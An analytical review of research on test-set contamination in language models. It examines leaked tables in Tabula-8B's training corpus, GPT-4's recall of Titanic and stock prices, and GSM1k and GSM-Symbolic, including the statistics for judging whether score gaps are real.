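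Researchers still use the n-gram search to dismiss contamination. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) examines whether leaked test items could explain one data-selection method's 2.05-point advantage over random selection. Removing 163 test items with a 13-word match changed the advantage to 2.10 points, and the paper concludes that this rules out contamination. The search can rule out verbatim copies, but it provides little evidence about rephrased ones.

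### The re-examination of Tabula-8B

Tables are even harder to search for than text, because the same data can circulate with renamed or reordered columns. The most detailed attempt is Gorla and Puduppully's study of Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained further on T4. T4 is a public corpus of about 4 million tables from web pages and GitHub. Tabula-8B's developers reported that, with a few demonstrations, it was 5 to 15 points more accurate than established methods for tables. They acknowledged that up to a third of their test tables might also be in T4, but expected this to have little effect.

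Gorla and Puduppully tested the model again on 165 datasets from Kaggle, with four demonstrations per prompt. Of these datasets, 64 have two classes and 55 usually have more. The other 46 are quartile tasks, where the answer is a number such as a price and the model must choose which of four ranges it falls in. Each range holds about a quarter of the values, so always guessing the most common range scores a little over 25%.

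Nearly all of Tabula-8B's lift over this baseline was on the quartile tasks. The median lift was about 33 points on those tasks, 2.5 points on the two-class datasets and slightly below zero on the remaining datasets. Of the 20 datasets with the highest accuracy, 11 were about stock prices.

Gorla and Puduppully then searched T4 for the ten datasets with the highest accuracy and found three kinds of leaks across eight of them.

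In the simplest case, T4 contained a complete copy of a test dataset, including the labels. The dataset describes 753 married women in the US, and the task is to predict whether each was in the labour force. The copy had slightly different column names, such as "k618" instead of "kids618" for the number of older children, and its labels were "yes" and "no" instead of 1 and 0. Tabula-8B was right 99.6% of the time on this dataset.

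The model may not have needed the copy, however, because the prompts include the hours each woman worked. In the published examples, a woman with 1,640 hours was in the labour force and one with 0 hours wasn't, so a model could probably get most answers from the hours alone.

In other cases, the test records were scattered across several tables in the corpus, with the target value included. The Bitcoin task is to predict the quartile of the day's closing price. The record for 27 May 2019 appeared in three parts of T4 and the one for 20 April 2021 in four, always with the closing price. Gorla and Puduppully found similar matches for Netflix, Yahoo and Tesla stock data. But a model can also solve these tasks without recalling the records, because the prompt gives an "adjusted" closing price that is usually the same as the closing price. The model then only has to find the range that contains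 it.

In the third kind of leak, the training data contains the answers but not the test records. In a dataset of workouts on Peloton exercise bikes, the task is to predict the day of the week from a prompt that includes the date, and Tabula-8B's accuracy was 99.4%. The researchers searched T4 for workout numbers, times and instructors and found no match. They then searched for one of the test dates, 30 November 2021, together with the word "Tuesday", and found 844 records, mostly from power grid monitoring and the rest from sources such as bus timetables and transit delays. A model could have learned from these records which day it was, without being able to work out weekdays from dates.

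This is closer to world knowledge than to recall of a test item, though Gorla and Puduppully call it task leakage. The facts are true, useful and independent of the Peloton data. They make the score invalid as a measure of reasoning about tables, but they would not be a problem for a company that wanted to label its records with weekdays. The researchers also give the count for only one date.

### What the model learned from tables

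To find out what training on tables had contributed, Gorla and Puduppully trained two comparison models from the same Llama 3 8B. The first, Alpaca, learned from 50,000 general instructions and answers without tables, such as tips for staying healthy. The second, Alpaca+Q, also learned from 10,000 quartile questions, to teach it the answer format. The questions came from 20 of the 46 quartile datasets, which left 26 for the comparison.

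| Model | Accuracy, 119 classification datasets | Lift, 119 classification datasets | Lift, 26 quartile datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.7% | −9.4 | −16.7 |
| Alpaca | 58.6% | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Alpaca+Q | not reported | not reported | 25.8 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 6.5 | 34.0 |

On the classification datasets, Alpaca reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy without being trained on any tables. Gorla and Puduppully take this as evidence that most of the performance comes from following instructions. But always guessing the most common class would reach about 90% of Tabula-8B's accuracy, so neither model did much better than that baseline. Alpaca's lift, its gain over the baseline, was only a quarter of Tabula-8B's.

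The leaks don't explain the difference between the two models either. When the researchers excluded the five classification datasets with known problems, Tabula-8B's average advantage over Alpaca fell only from 4.9 to 4.1 points. Some of the remaining 114 datasets may also have leaked, but nobody has searched the training data for them.

On the quartile tasks, teaching Alpaca the format closed 71% of the gap between it and Tabula-8B. The rest of Tabula-8B's advantage was concentrated in 12 stock and other financial datasets, where its lift was 66.1 points, against 48.2 for Alpaca+Q. On the other 14 datasets, the two models' lifts were nearly equal, at 6.5 and 6.7 points. Gorla and Puduppully attribute Tabula-8B's remaining advantage to contamination.

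This is plausible, but the comparison has weaknesses. The financial datasets are also the ones where the adjusted price offers a shortcut, and a model with more practice at reading tables might be better at using that shortcut. Alpaca+Q also learned more than a format, since its training questions included gold prices and the stock price of the games company Roblox.

The near-zero difference on the other datasets also depends on which ones were left for testing. Of the 20 datasets used to train Alpaca+Q, 18 were unrelated to asset prices. On those 18, Tabula-8B has an average lift of about 35 points, based on the published accuracies. On the 14 left for testing, Tabula-8B was barely better than guessing, so there was hardly any advantage to explain.

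The control, Alpaca+Q, may itself have been trained on test data. Four of its training datasets were about insurance costs, and one of the test datasets is about medical insurance prices. Alpaca+Q scored 83.4% on that test dataset, and Tabula-8B scored 65.9%. If the training and test datasets are versions of the same table, as their names suggest, Alpaca+Q was trained on the answers. On the remaining test datasets, Tabula-8B leads by only about one point.

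Gorla and Puduppully acknowledge that they could not search all of T4, which consists of millions of files. They looked instead for specific names and values from the datasets with the highest scores. This method can find leaks but cannot rule them out. The search covers one model and about half of that model's original benchmark.

Searching for only the top-scoring datasets also can't show whether leaked datasets score higher than others. The benchmark contains several copies of the Diabetes table that GPT-4 could complete from memory. A table that common is probably in T4 too, but Tabula-8B's accuracy on the two-class versions was only 68% to 71%, compared with 65% for always guessing "no diabetes". To measure how much a leak adds to the score, researchers have to control which test items go into the training data.

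## Comparing seen and unseen tables before and after changing numbers and format

Outsiders can change how test items look in the prompt, even though they can't choose which items go into a commercial model's training data. In the main experiment of their 2024 study, Bordt and colleagues altered digits and column names in ten tables, in ways that barely affect the prediction task but make a memorised row harder to recognise. If recall raises a model's score, these changes should lower its accuracy on tables it has memorised and make little difference on the others.

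The five seen datasets were Titanic, Adult, Diabetes, Wine and Iris, all of which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could recite at least in part. The five unseen ones were Spaceship Titanic, ACS Income, ACS Travel, ICU and FICO, where the tests had found no evidence of memorisation.

For comparison, Bordt and colleagues trained two standard methods on each table: logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. Both had far more training data than the 20 demonstrations in each prompt. In the earlier version of the study, the researchers trained them on every row outside the test set.

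### One row in four formats

The first flower in the Iris file looks like this in the four formats:

| Column | Original | Perturbed | Task | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | sepal_length = 5.1 | sepal_length = 5.2 | Length of Sepal (cm) = 5.21 | X1 = 2.65 |
| Sepal width | sepal_width = 3.5 | sepal_width = 3.4 | Width of Sepal (cm) = 3.43 | X2 = −2.76 |
| Petal length | petal_length = 1.4 | petal_length = 1.3 | Length of Petal (cm) = 1.30 | X3 = 4.69 |
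| Petal width | petal_width = 0.2 | petal_width = 0.2 | Width of Petal (cm) = 0.19 | X4 = 4.33 |
| Species | Iris-setosa | Iris-setosa | Setosa | 0 |

The original format keeps the names and values from the CSV file, and the prompt tells the model which dataset they come from.

In the perturbed format, the prompt still names the dataset, but the numbers are slightly wrong. The rule is to change at least one digit of every non-zero value, so that the value shifts by about 1%, and to replace names and other unique identifiers with ones that don't occur in the file. Iris values have too few digits to follow this rule exactly. The petal length above changes by 7%, and the petal width stays the same because the smallest possible change would be 50%.

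The task format starts from the perturbed rows and also changes how they look. "BMI" becomes "Body mass index", a code such as "0" becomes "False", and most numbers get two decimal places. The prompt no longer names the dataset and only describes the task.

The statistical format removes all meaning from the columns, so a drop in accuracy there could come from lost world knowledge as easily as from lost recall. Only the first three formats are therefore useful for measuring the effect of memorisation.

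Logistic regression tests whether the changes damaged the data. Its accuracy on each table stayed within about a point across formats, so the numbers still contained the information needed to predict the label.

### GPT-4's accuracy in the first three formats

The table gives accuracies in per cent, with standard errors for GPT-4. The last two columns refer to the original data.

| Dataset | Original | Perturbed | Task | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
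|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic (seen) | 96 ± 1 | 82 ± 1 | 80 ± 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Adult (seen) | 81 ± 1 | 81 ± 1 | 79 ± 1 | 86 | 87 |
| Diabetes (seen) | 74 ± 2 | 73 ± 2 | 73 ± 2 | 78 | 75 |
| Wine (seen) | 96 ± 1 | 95 ± 2 | 87 ± 3 | 98 | 96 |
| Iris (seen) | 99 ± 1 | 95 ± 2 | 95 ± 2 | 97 | 95 |
| Spaceship Titanic (unseen) | 67 ± 1 | 67 ± 1 | 65 ± 2 | 78 | 78 |
| ACS Income (unseen) | 78 ± 1 | 78 ± 1 | 77 ± 1 | 80 | 80 |
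| ICU (unseen) | 69 ± 5 | 71 ± 5 | 71 ± 5 | 76 | 66 |
| FICO (unseen) | 67 ± 1 | 67 ± 2 | 68 ± 1 | 70 | 69 |
| ACS Travel (unseen) | 62 ± 2 | 62 ± 2 | 65 ± 1 | 64 | 67 |

Bordt and colleagues write that GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five seen datasets in the original format, but by their accuracy figures it did so on only two, Titanic and Iris. On Iris it led by two percentage points, or about three flowers out of 150. GPT-4 never beat logistic regression on the unseen datasets in the original format.

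On the original data, GPT-4 averaged 89.2% on the seen tables and 68.6% on the unseen ones, a gap of 20.6 points. Most of this gap exists because the seen tables are easier, not because of memorisation, since logistic regression also scored 14.0 points higher on them.

Comparing GPT-4 with logistic regression within each group is more informative. In the original format, GPT-4 was on average 1.6 points ahead on the seen tables and 5.0 points behind on the unseen ones. In the task format, it was 4.8 points behind on the seen tables and 4.4 behind on the unseen ones, so its relative advantage on familiar data had disappeared. Bordt and colleagues note that without a check for memorisation, they might have concluded that few-shot learning with GPT-4 often beats the standard methods.

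### Subtracting the drop on unseen tables

A change of format could lower accuracy for reasons other than lost recall. The unseen tables give an estimate of that cost, which one can subtract from the drop on the seen tables. Statisticians call the result a difference-in-differences. Each table serves as its own comparison, so it doesn't matter that the seen tables are easier. For GPT-4, going from the original to the task format, the calculation is

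(89.2 − 82.8) − (68.6 − 69.2) = 6.4 − (−0.6) = 7.0 points.

The other results, calculated from the published accuracies in the same way, are smaller:

| Model and change | Average on seen tables | Average on unseen tables | Difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original to perturbed | 89.2 → 85.2 | 68.6 → 69.0 | 4.4 points |
| GPT-4, original to task | 89.2 → 82.8 | 68.6 → 69.2 | 7.0 points |
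| GPT-3.5, original to perturbed | 83.8 → 82.4 | 63.4 → 63.0 | 1.0 point |
| GPT-3.5, original to task | 83.8 → 80.8 | 63.4 → 63.6 | 3.2 points |

Bordt and colleagues report an average drop of 6 points on memorised datasets, which matches GPT-4's loss in the task format. GPT-3.5 lost half as much.

The difference is probably not an accident of which tables were in which group, even though each group has only five. Ten tables can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways. For GPT-4, only 5 of these splits give a difference at least as large as the actual one, under either change of format. However, the size of the difference depends heavily on one table.

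### The influence of Titanic

| Seen dataset | Random rows GPT-4 could complete | Drop, original to perturbed | Drop, original to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 92% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Titanic | 89% | 14 points | 16 points |
| Wine | 51% | 1 point | 9 points |
| Diabetes | 32% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Adult | 0% | none | 2 points |

GPT-4 lost 20 points across the five tables in the perturbed format, 14 of them on Titanic, and 32 points in the task format, 16 of them on Titanic. Without Titanic, the average drops are 1.5 and 4.0 points. The 6-point average does not reliably predict the drop on another memorised dataset, which could be close to zero or more than twice as large.

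GPT-4's 96% accuracy on Titanic is hard to explain without recall. Boosted trees reached only 80%, which suggests that the columns don't contain enough information to predict survival that accurately. When the researchers replaced the names and altered the digits, GPT-4 fell to 82%, about what a good predictor achieves. They made both changes at once, so we can't tell which mattered more. The names are the more likely cue, because a name identifies a passenger and GPT-4 could nearly always supply the name from the rest of the row. GPT-4 may have learned some passengers' fates from historical accounts rather than from the dataset, but this would still be recall of the answer.

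The result on Adult also fits this explanation. For most test items GPT-4 had nothing to recall, and altering the digits made no difference.

The Diabetes table fits this pattern less well. GPT-4 could fill in an exact medical score for 97% of the patients, but it predicted the diagnosis correctly only 74% of the time, less often than logistic regression. It had clearly memorised much of the file, but this seems to have helped it little on the few-shot test, perhaps because the if-then sentences were too different from the lines of the CSV file to trigger recall.

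On Wine, GPT-4 lost only one point in the perturbed format and another eight in the task format. If it had recognised individual wines by their exact measurements, most of the loss should have come when the digits were altered. It may instead have used general knowledge of the dataset, such as the typical values for each type of wine, and been unable to apply it without the familiar column names. Those names may also have helped legitimately.

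### Other explanations for the drop

The subtraction assumes that, without memorisation, changing the format would have affected both groups of tables equally, but there are some reasons to doubt this.

The task format changed some tables more than others. The ACS tables already had plain English labels, such as "Usual hours worked per week past 12 months" and "Regular high school diploma", so there was little to spell out. Adult had abbreviations such as "Self-emp-inc" and "HS-grad". A model used to these abbreviations might do worse with new labels even if it had never memorised a row. The perturbed format largely avoids this problem because it keeps the original column names.

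Some of the unseen tables also couldn't have shown much of a drop. GPT-3.5 scored 54% on ACS Travel, which has two possible answers, so its accuracy was already close to the 50% expected from guessing. ICU has only 102 patients, and the resulting standard error of 5 points could hide a moderate drop.

Adult and ACS Income are the best-matched pair, because researchers designed ACS Income to resemble Adult. GPT-4's accuracy didn't change on either table in the perturbed format, and in the task format it fell by two points on Adult and one on ACS Income. GPT-4 trailed logistic regression by five points on Adult, the seen table, but by only two on ACS Income, the unseen one. This pair therefore provides no evidence of overfitting, which makes sense because GPT-4 hadn't memorised Adult's random rows. Titanic has no similarly close match, since Spaceship Titanic has little in common with it besides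 the name.

Another objection is that the supposedly unseen tables may have been in GPT-4's training data. The version in this experiment had training data up to December 2023, after the release of Spaceship Titanic. Ronval and colleagues found that this version contained information about that dataset, as Bordt and colleagues had also noticed. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*, argue that memorisation tests are too coarse to detect contamination in tables.

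This objection probably doesn't weaken the conclusion. If GPT-4 had recalled answers for the unseen tables, altering the digits should have lowered its accuracy there too, and the measured difference between the groups would understate the real one. Older versions of GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, did just as well. In their earlier study, Bordt and colleagues found that these versions scored 69% on Spaceship Titanic, against 67% for the newer version, and 98% on Titanic. The earlier study also included a table of pneumonia patients that GPT-4 couldn't have memorised, because it had never been on the public internet. GPT-4 again did worse than both standard methods, scoring 81% against their 90%.

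The changes may also have removed useful information. The logistic regression results don't rule this out for names, because the method can make little use of a column in which almost every value is different. A language model can use a title such as "Master", which marked a passenger as a boy, and children were more likely to survive. But the table also has columns for age and sex, and GPT-4 still scored 82% after the change, so the loss of such clues is unlikely to explain the 14-point drop.

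Bordt and colleagues accept that their two groups of tables differ in ways other than memorisation. They argue that these differences are highly unlikely to explain both GPT-4's results relative to logistic regression and the drops between formats, especially since the models performed well under the same changes on the unseen tables. They also say it would have been better to insert datasets into the training data at random. Their argument is convincing for Titanic but less convincing for the smaller drops on the other tables, partly because of the results from two other models.

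### The same prompts with Llama and Gemma

Bordt and colleagues gave the same prompts to two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B. Neither seems to have memorised whole datasets apart from Iris, so if verbatim memorisation causes the drop on the popular tables, the drop should have been smaller for these models than for GPT-4.

The drop was smaller for Llama and Gemma. Llama's average on the popular tables fell by 1.2 points in the perturbed format and 3.0 in the task format, and Gemma's fell by 1.6 and 2.8. On Titanic, both models scored 81%, compared with GPT-4's 96%, and altering the digits and names lowered their scores by only one or two points.

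But GPT-3.5 also lost about 3 points in the task format, even though it had memorised much more. Results on individual tables suggest that reformatting can lower accuracy without any loss of recall. Llama lost 5 points on Adult and Gemma lost 4, although the row tests had found no evidence that either model knew Adult's random rows. Llama also lost 6 points on FICO, one of the tables that served as unseen for GPT-4. Memorisation may therefore not explain all of GPT-4's 6-point drop. The open models may also have been trained on these tables, in which case their results are not a clean control.

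Iris is the only table on which all four models scored lower after the digits changed. GPT-3.5 lost 3 points, GPT-4 lost 4, Llama lost 4 and Gemma lost 7, while logistic regression lost nothing. The four results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 150 flowers, and 3 points is only four or five flowers. Still, the drops are what one would expect if all four models had memorised some of the table.

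### Forecasting prices before and after the training cutoff

Splitting one source by date also gives comparable seen and unseen data. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the name of a financial series, the year, and the values on 20 consecutive days, then asked for the next day's value. Both models' training data ended in 2021, so they could have seen the prices for 2020 but not 2022.

The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value. The researchers capped each day's error at 2% so that a few bad forecasts wouldn't dominate the average. The baseline predicts that the value will be the same as the day before.

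| Series | GPT-3.5, 2020 | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-3.5, 2022 | GPT-4, 2022 | Baseline, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar to yuan | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| US dollar to euro | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| NASDAQ | 0.65 | 0.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| MSCI World | 0.82 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Netflix | 0.68 | 0.25 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.47 |

GPT-4's error on the NASDAQ stock index was 0.07% for 2020 and 1.30% for 2022. This contrast alone doesn't prove that GPT-4 recalled the 2020 prices, because years with larger daily price movements are harder to forecast. Bordt and colleagues give the baseline only for 2022, so readers can't check how hard 2020 was to forecast.

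Comparing the two models within each year avoids this problem, since they forecast the same prices. In 2022, GPT-4 was hardly better than GPT-3.5 on the NASDAQ, and both did worse than repeating the previous day's value on all five series. Yet for 2020, GPT-4's NASDAQ error was about a ninth of GPT-3.5's. A model with no forecasting skill in 2022 is very unlikely to have done this well in 2020 without knowing many of the prices. The same comparison gives strong evidence of recall for Netflix and the MSCI World stock index. For the two exchange rates, however, the models performed so similarly in 2020 that a calmer market could explain most of the change.

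GPT-3.5's NASDAQ errors ranged from 0.36% to 0.98% for 2010 to 2019, compared with 1.35% in 2022. The model may have recalled some of the earlier prices, or 2022 may just have been harder to predict.

### Few-shot tasks from before and after training

Whole benchmarks can also be compared by date. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested 12 models on 16 text classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or whether one sentence follows from another. Five of the models were from the GPT-3 series and seven were open models, including GPT-J, LLaMA and Vicuna. In 136 of the 192 model-task pairs, the task came out before developers collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it came out afterwards.

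Li and Flanigan counted how often a model had positive lift. According to their published few-shot accuracies, this happened in about 67% of model-task combinations for older tasks and 21% for newer ones.

The gap between older and newer tasks remains among the four models with the oldest training data, which beat the baseline in 18 of 36 cases on older tasks and in 3 of 28 on newer ones. Looking at these models separately is useful because the earliest models have the most tasks that count as new, so the gap across all models could arise because newer tasks were tested mostly on weaker models.

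The newer tasks may also be harder, so Li and Flanigan left out tasks known to be hard for language models, such as GSM8K. They also trained models on each remaining task and found no relation between the resulting accuracy and the task's release date. This helps, but a task that is easy to learn from thousands of examples may still be hard to do from a prompt. For example, some of the newer tasks use unusual labels, such as "hawkish" and "dovish" for statements about central bank policy.

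Some failures also seem to have little to do with understanding the task. One open model got only 0.1% of answers right on two sets of news sentences, far worse than picking labels at random, so it was probably not producing valid labels at all.

Li and Flanigan report that on tasks with no sign of contamination, the models did significantly better than the baseline in only 1 of 51 combinations, with or without demonstrations. They started with the 56 combinations involving newer tasks and removed five in which the model could generate examples of the task when asked. The examples didn't have to match anything in the dataset, and a capable model can often invent examples of a task it has never seen, so this rule tends to remove the best models. One of the excluded cases was GPT-3.5 on the central bank task, where it scored 63.5% against a baseline of 49.4%. That task's developers had tried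 it on GPT-3 models before its release, so OpenAI may have received the data that way, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI trained on it.

Li and Flanigan also compare two GPT-3 models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. They report that the later model improved on tasks from before 2021 but got worse on more recent ones, and they take this to suggest that its extra training had covered the older tasks. Without demonstrations in the prompt, the later model did get worse on five of the seven recent tasks, but with demonstrations it improved on five of the seven. Three of the recent tasks it improved on with demonstrations had appeared by the time its training data ended, so the few-shot results are compatible with contamination, but they don't show the decline on which the argument depends.

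Li and Flanigan use the term "task contamination" for any training examples of the task, not only test items, because a model that has learned from thousands of such examples is no longer a few-shot learner. They searched the data used to turn LLaMA into the chat models Alpaca and Vicuna and found small numbers of these examples, including eight sentiment questions in Alpaca's data. Alpaca was 14.6 points more accurate than LLaMA on the matching benchmark, but it also gained 24.2 points on a task for which they found no examples. General practice in following instructions could explain both gains.

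Li and Flanigan's closest test of memorised answers used Spider, a benchmark in which models translate questions into database queries. They withheld the names of the tables and columns, so a query that matched the original exactly was good evidence of memorisation. Across models, the number of exact matches had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on the ordinary version of the test. But models that memorise more also tend to be more capable in other ways, and Li and Flanigan say they could not determine how much of the improvement came from contamination.

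The same difficulty affects a comparison by Ronval and colleagues that includes GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. They gave 15 models a contamination score based on their tests and measured accuracy on tables with one demonstration per class. The five closed models had the highest contamination scores and the highest accuracies, from 68% to 78%. Among these five, though, the most contaminated model, Gemini 1.0, was 10 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4. Each accuracy is an average over both old tables, such as Iris, and a thyroid cancer dataset that appeared after the models' training. It is therefore unclear from these averages whether the closed models did better because they had memorised the old tables or because they were better at the task.

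## Changing the numbers in maths problems

Changing the numbers in a maths problem usually changes the answer, so a model that has only stored the old answer gets the altered problem wrong. The method of solution stays the same, unlike in tests that change the rules of a task. This is a stricter test than altering digits in a table, as Bordt and colleagues did, because the label there stayed the same and a model that still recognised the row could have recalled the right answer.

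Most of this research uses GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Its 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions each take a few steps of basic arithmetic. To check models for overfitting to GSM8K, some researchers wrote a new test set of the same kind, and others turned existing questions into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Nearly all the accuracies below are for models from 2024 or earlier.

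### A newly written twin of GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a test set built at Scale AI. The researchers paid people to write the problems and banned them from using chatbots. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one with the same number. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed.

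Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, and models make more mistakes with larger numbers. The researchers therefore removed another 170 problems so that the answers matched GSM8K's in size, which left 1,205.

The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 from GSM1k, but that test can't rule out a small difference in difficulty. The researchers also tested two older models trained on data from before GSM8K and found almost no difference between their scores on the two sets. However, the largest version of one of them, GPT-2, scored below 1% on both, which is too low to reveal a difference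 in difficulty.

The gap in the table is accuracy on GSM8K minus accuracy on GSM1k. Each prompt contained five demonstrations from the GSM8K training set.

| Model family | Models tested | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Yi (chat versions) | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 |
| Llama 2 | 3 | −1.1 to 2.5 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 |
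| Claude 2.1 and 3 | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 |

Going by the published test statistics, 17 of the 63 models did significantly worse on GSM1k at the 5% level, and two did significantly better. Chance alone would produce one or two in each direction.

The gaps are hard to explain by difficulty. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4%, while Llama 2 70B, which started at about the same level, fell from 55.2% to 54.4%. If the new problems were harder, both scores should have fallen by similar amounts. But Phi-2 still solved half of the new problems, so it had learned much more than the answers to GSM8K.

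The strongest models had almost no gap. Their developers may have taken more care to keep test questions out of the training data, or the models may be so good at such problems that having seen them adds little. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They argue that Mistral Large is the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and that the company is unlikely to have taken this care with only its largest model. But by their own figures, the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 had a gap of only 0.9 points, so the argument isn't very strong.

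### Does the gap come from memorised questions?

A gap alone doesn't show why a model does better on the public benchmark. If the cause is memorisation, models with larger gaps should also assign higher probabilities to the text of the GSM8K test set. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the log-likelihood per character, which is the sum of the log probabilities a model gives to each token of a test item, divided by the number of characters in the item. Dividing by characters makes models comparable even if they split text into different tokens.

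The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was 0.36 (p = 0.03). The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of a correlation, but the main text gives it as the correlation itself. If the main text is right, differences in likelihood account for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranking by gap.

Even this modest correlation may overstate the role of memorisation. A model trained on a lot of maths will assign a higher likelihood to any maths problem, even one it has not seen. Subtracting the log-likelihood that the model assigns to the GSM1k problems could correct for this.

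Several models don't fit the pattern. The base version of Mixtral 8x22B gave the test set the lowest likelihood of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave it the highest, yet their gaps were similar, at 2.0 and 2.6 points. Math-Shepherd, a Mistral model trained further on maths, had a gap of 7.2 points but a fairly low likelihood. Its developers had used a second model to reward correct steps in a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these rewards passed on information about GSM8K solutions but not the questions. The Llemma models, by contrast, had hardly any gap, although they gave the test set a high likelihood and their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems.

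Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembles GSM8K, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

### Templates with new names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from the GSM8K test set and replaced the names and numbers with variables. Each variable has a range of allowed values, and conditions ensure that the answer is a whole number. They generated 50 variants of each question and arranged the 5,000 variants into 50 test sets, each containing one variant of every question.

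In one template, the toys are a bag of building blocks, a bin of stuffed animals and a tower of stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to a given number, and the model has to work out how many balls were in the tube.

| Quantity | Original question | One variant | Range in the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 71 | 5 to 100 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 47 | 5 to 100 |
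| Stacking rings | 9 | 30 | 5 to 100 |
| Total | 62 | 238 | 100 to 500 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 90 | 85 to 200 |

Both versions need two additions and a subtraction, but a model that has stored the answer 14 can't use it in the variant.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. The prompt contained eight demonstrations with worked solutions and asked the model to reason step by step. A selection of the results:

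| Model | 100 original questions | Average on the variants | Standard deviation across the 50 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (chat version) | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 |

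Mirzadeh and colleagues mention contamination as one possible reason for the drops, but their main hypothesis is that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. They point out that a model's score could vary by 12 to 15 points between the 50 sets, even though the steps needed were identical. Accuracy also fell more when they changed the numbers than when they changed only the names.

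The test with new names is a poor measure of recall. If the numbers stay the same, so does the answer, and a model that recognises the problem despite the new names will still answer correctly.

### How large a gap can arise by chance

A score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If the questions are independent, the standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 90% accuracy on 100 questions, that is

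√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%.

The difference between two independent sets has a larger standard error than either score, because the variances add up. For two sets of 1,000 questions and 90% accuracy on both, it is

√(0.09/1000 + 0.09/1000) = 0.013, or 1.3 points.

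A comparison the size of the one between GSM8K and GSM1k can therefore usually detect a 4-point gap in a model at this level, but not a 1-point gap.

Pairing each variant with its original question makes a comparison more precise. GSM-Symbolic allows this because each variant belongs to a particular original, so differences in difficulty between templates largely cancel out. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 originals right and 84 of 100 variants, one per original. Treating these as unrelated samples gives the 6-point difference a standard error of 4.7 points. If the results differ in only six pairs, and in each of these the model solved the original and failed the variant, the paired standard error is only 2.4 points. Calculating this requires the result for every question, not just the two totals.

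**Clustering** works against the evaluator. The 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent questions, because a model that can't solve one version of a template will probably fail on many of the others. If each template has *k* variants, and the results for variants of the same template have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)).

Adding new templates reduces the standard error more than adding variants of existing ones. At 90% accuracy, the standard error for 5,000 independent questions would be 0.4 points. With 100 templates, 50 variants of each, and a correlation of 0.5 between results on variants of the same template, it is 2.1 points. With 1,000 templates, five variants of each, and the same correlation, it would be 0.7 points.

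### The dispute over significance

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 post on the blog track of the machine learning conference ICLR, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov argue that chance explains much of what Mirzadeh and colleagues found surprising.

They first consider the variation between the 50 sets. Some variation is expected because models sometimes make slips in arithmetic. If a model has an 82% chance of solving each question, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 3.8 points by chance alone. Phi-3.5 mini's scores had a standard deviation of 3.4. With that much spread, the best and worst of 50 sets should be about 15 points apart, as Mirzadeh and colleagues observed.

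Ivanova and colleagues then compared each model's scores on the original questions and the variants using Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions. The scores differed significantly for only 4 of the 25 models. Gemma 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better.

Two of those four results are probably not real. The GSM-Symbolic results table gives the base and chat versions of Gemma 7B the same score on the variants, 25.6%. Their scores on the original questions are 50% and 33% respectively. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score on the variants. This looks like a copying error, and in a later repeat of the experiment, Gemma 7B scored 48% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants.

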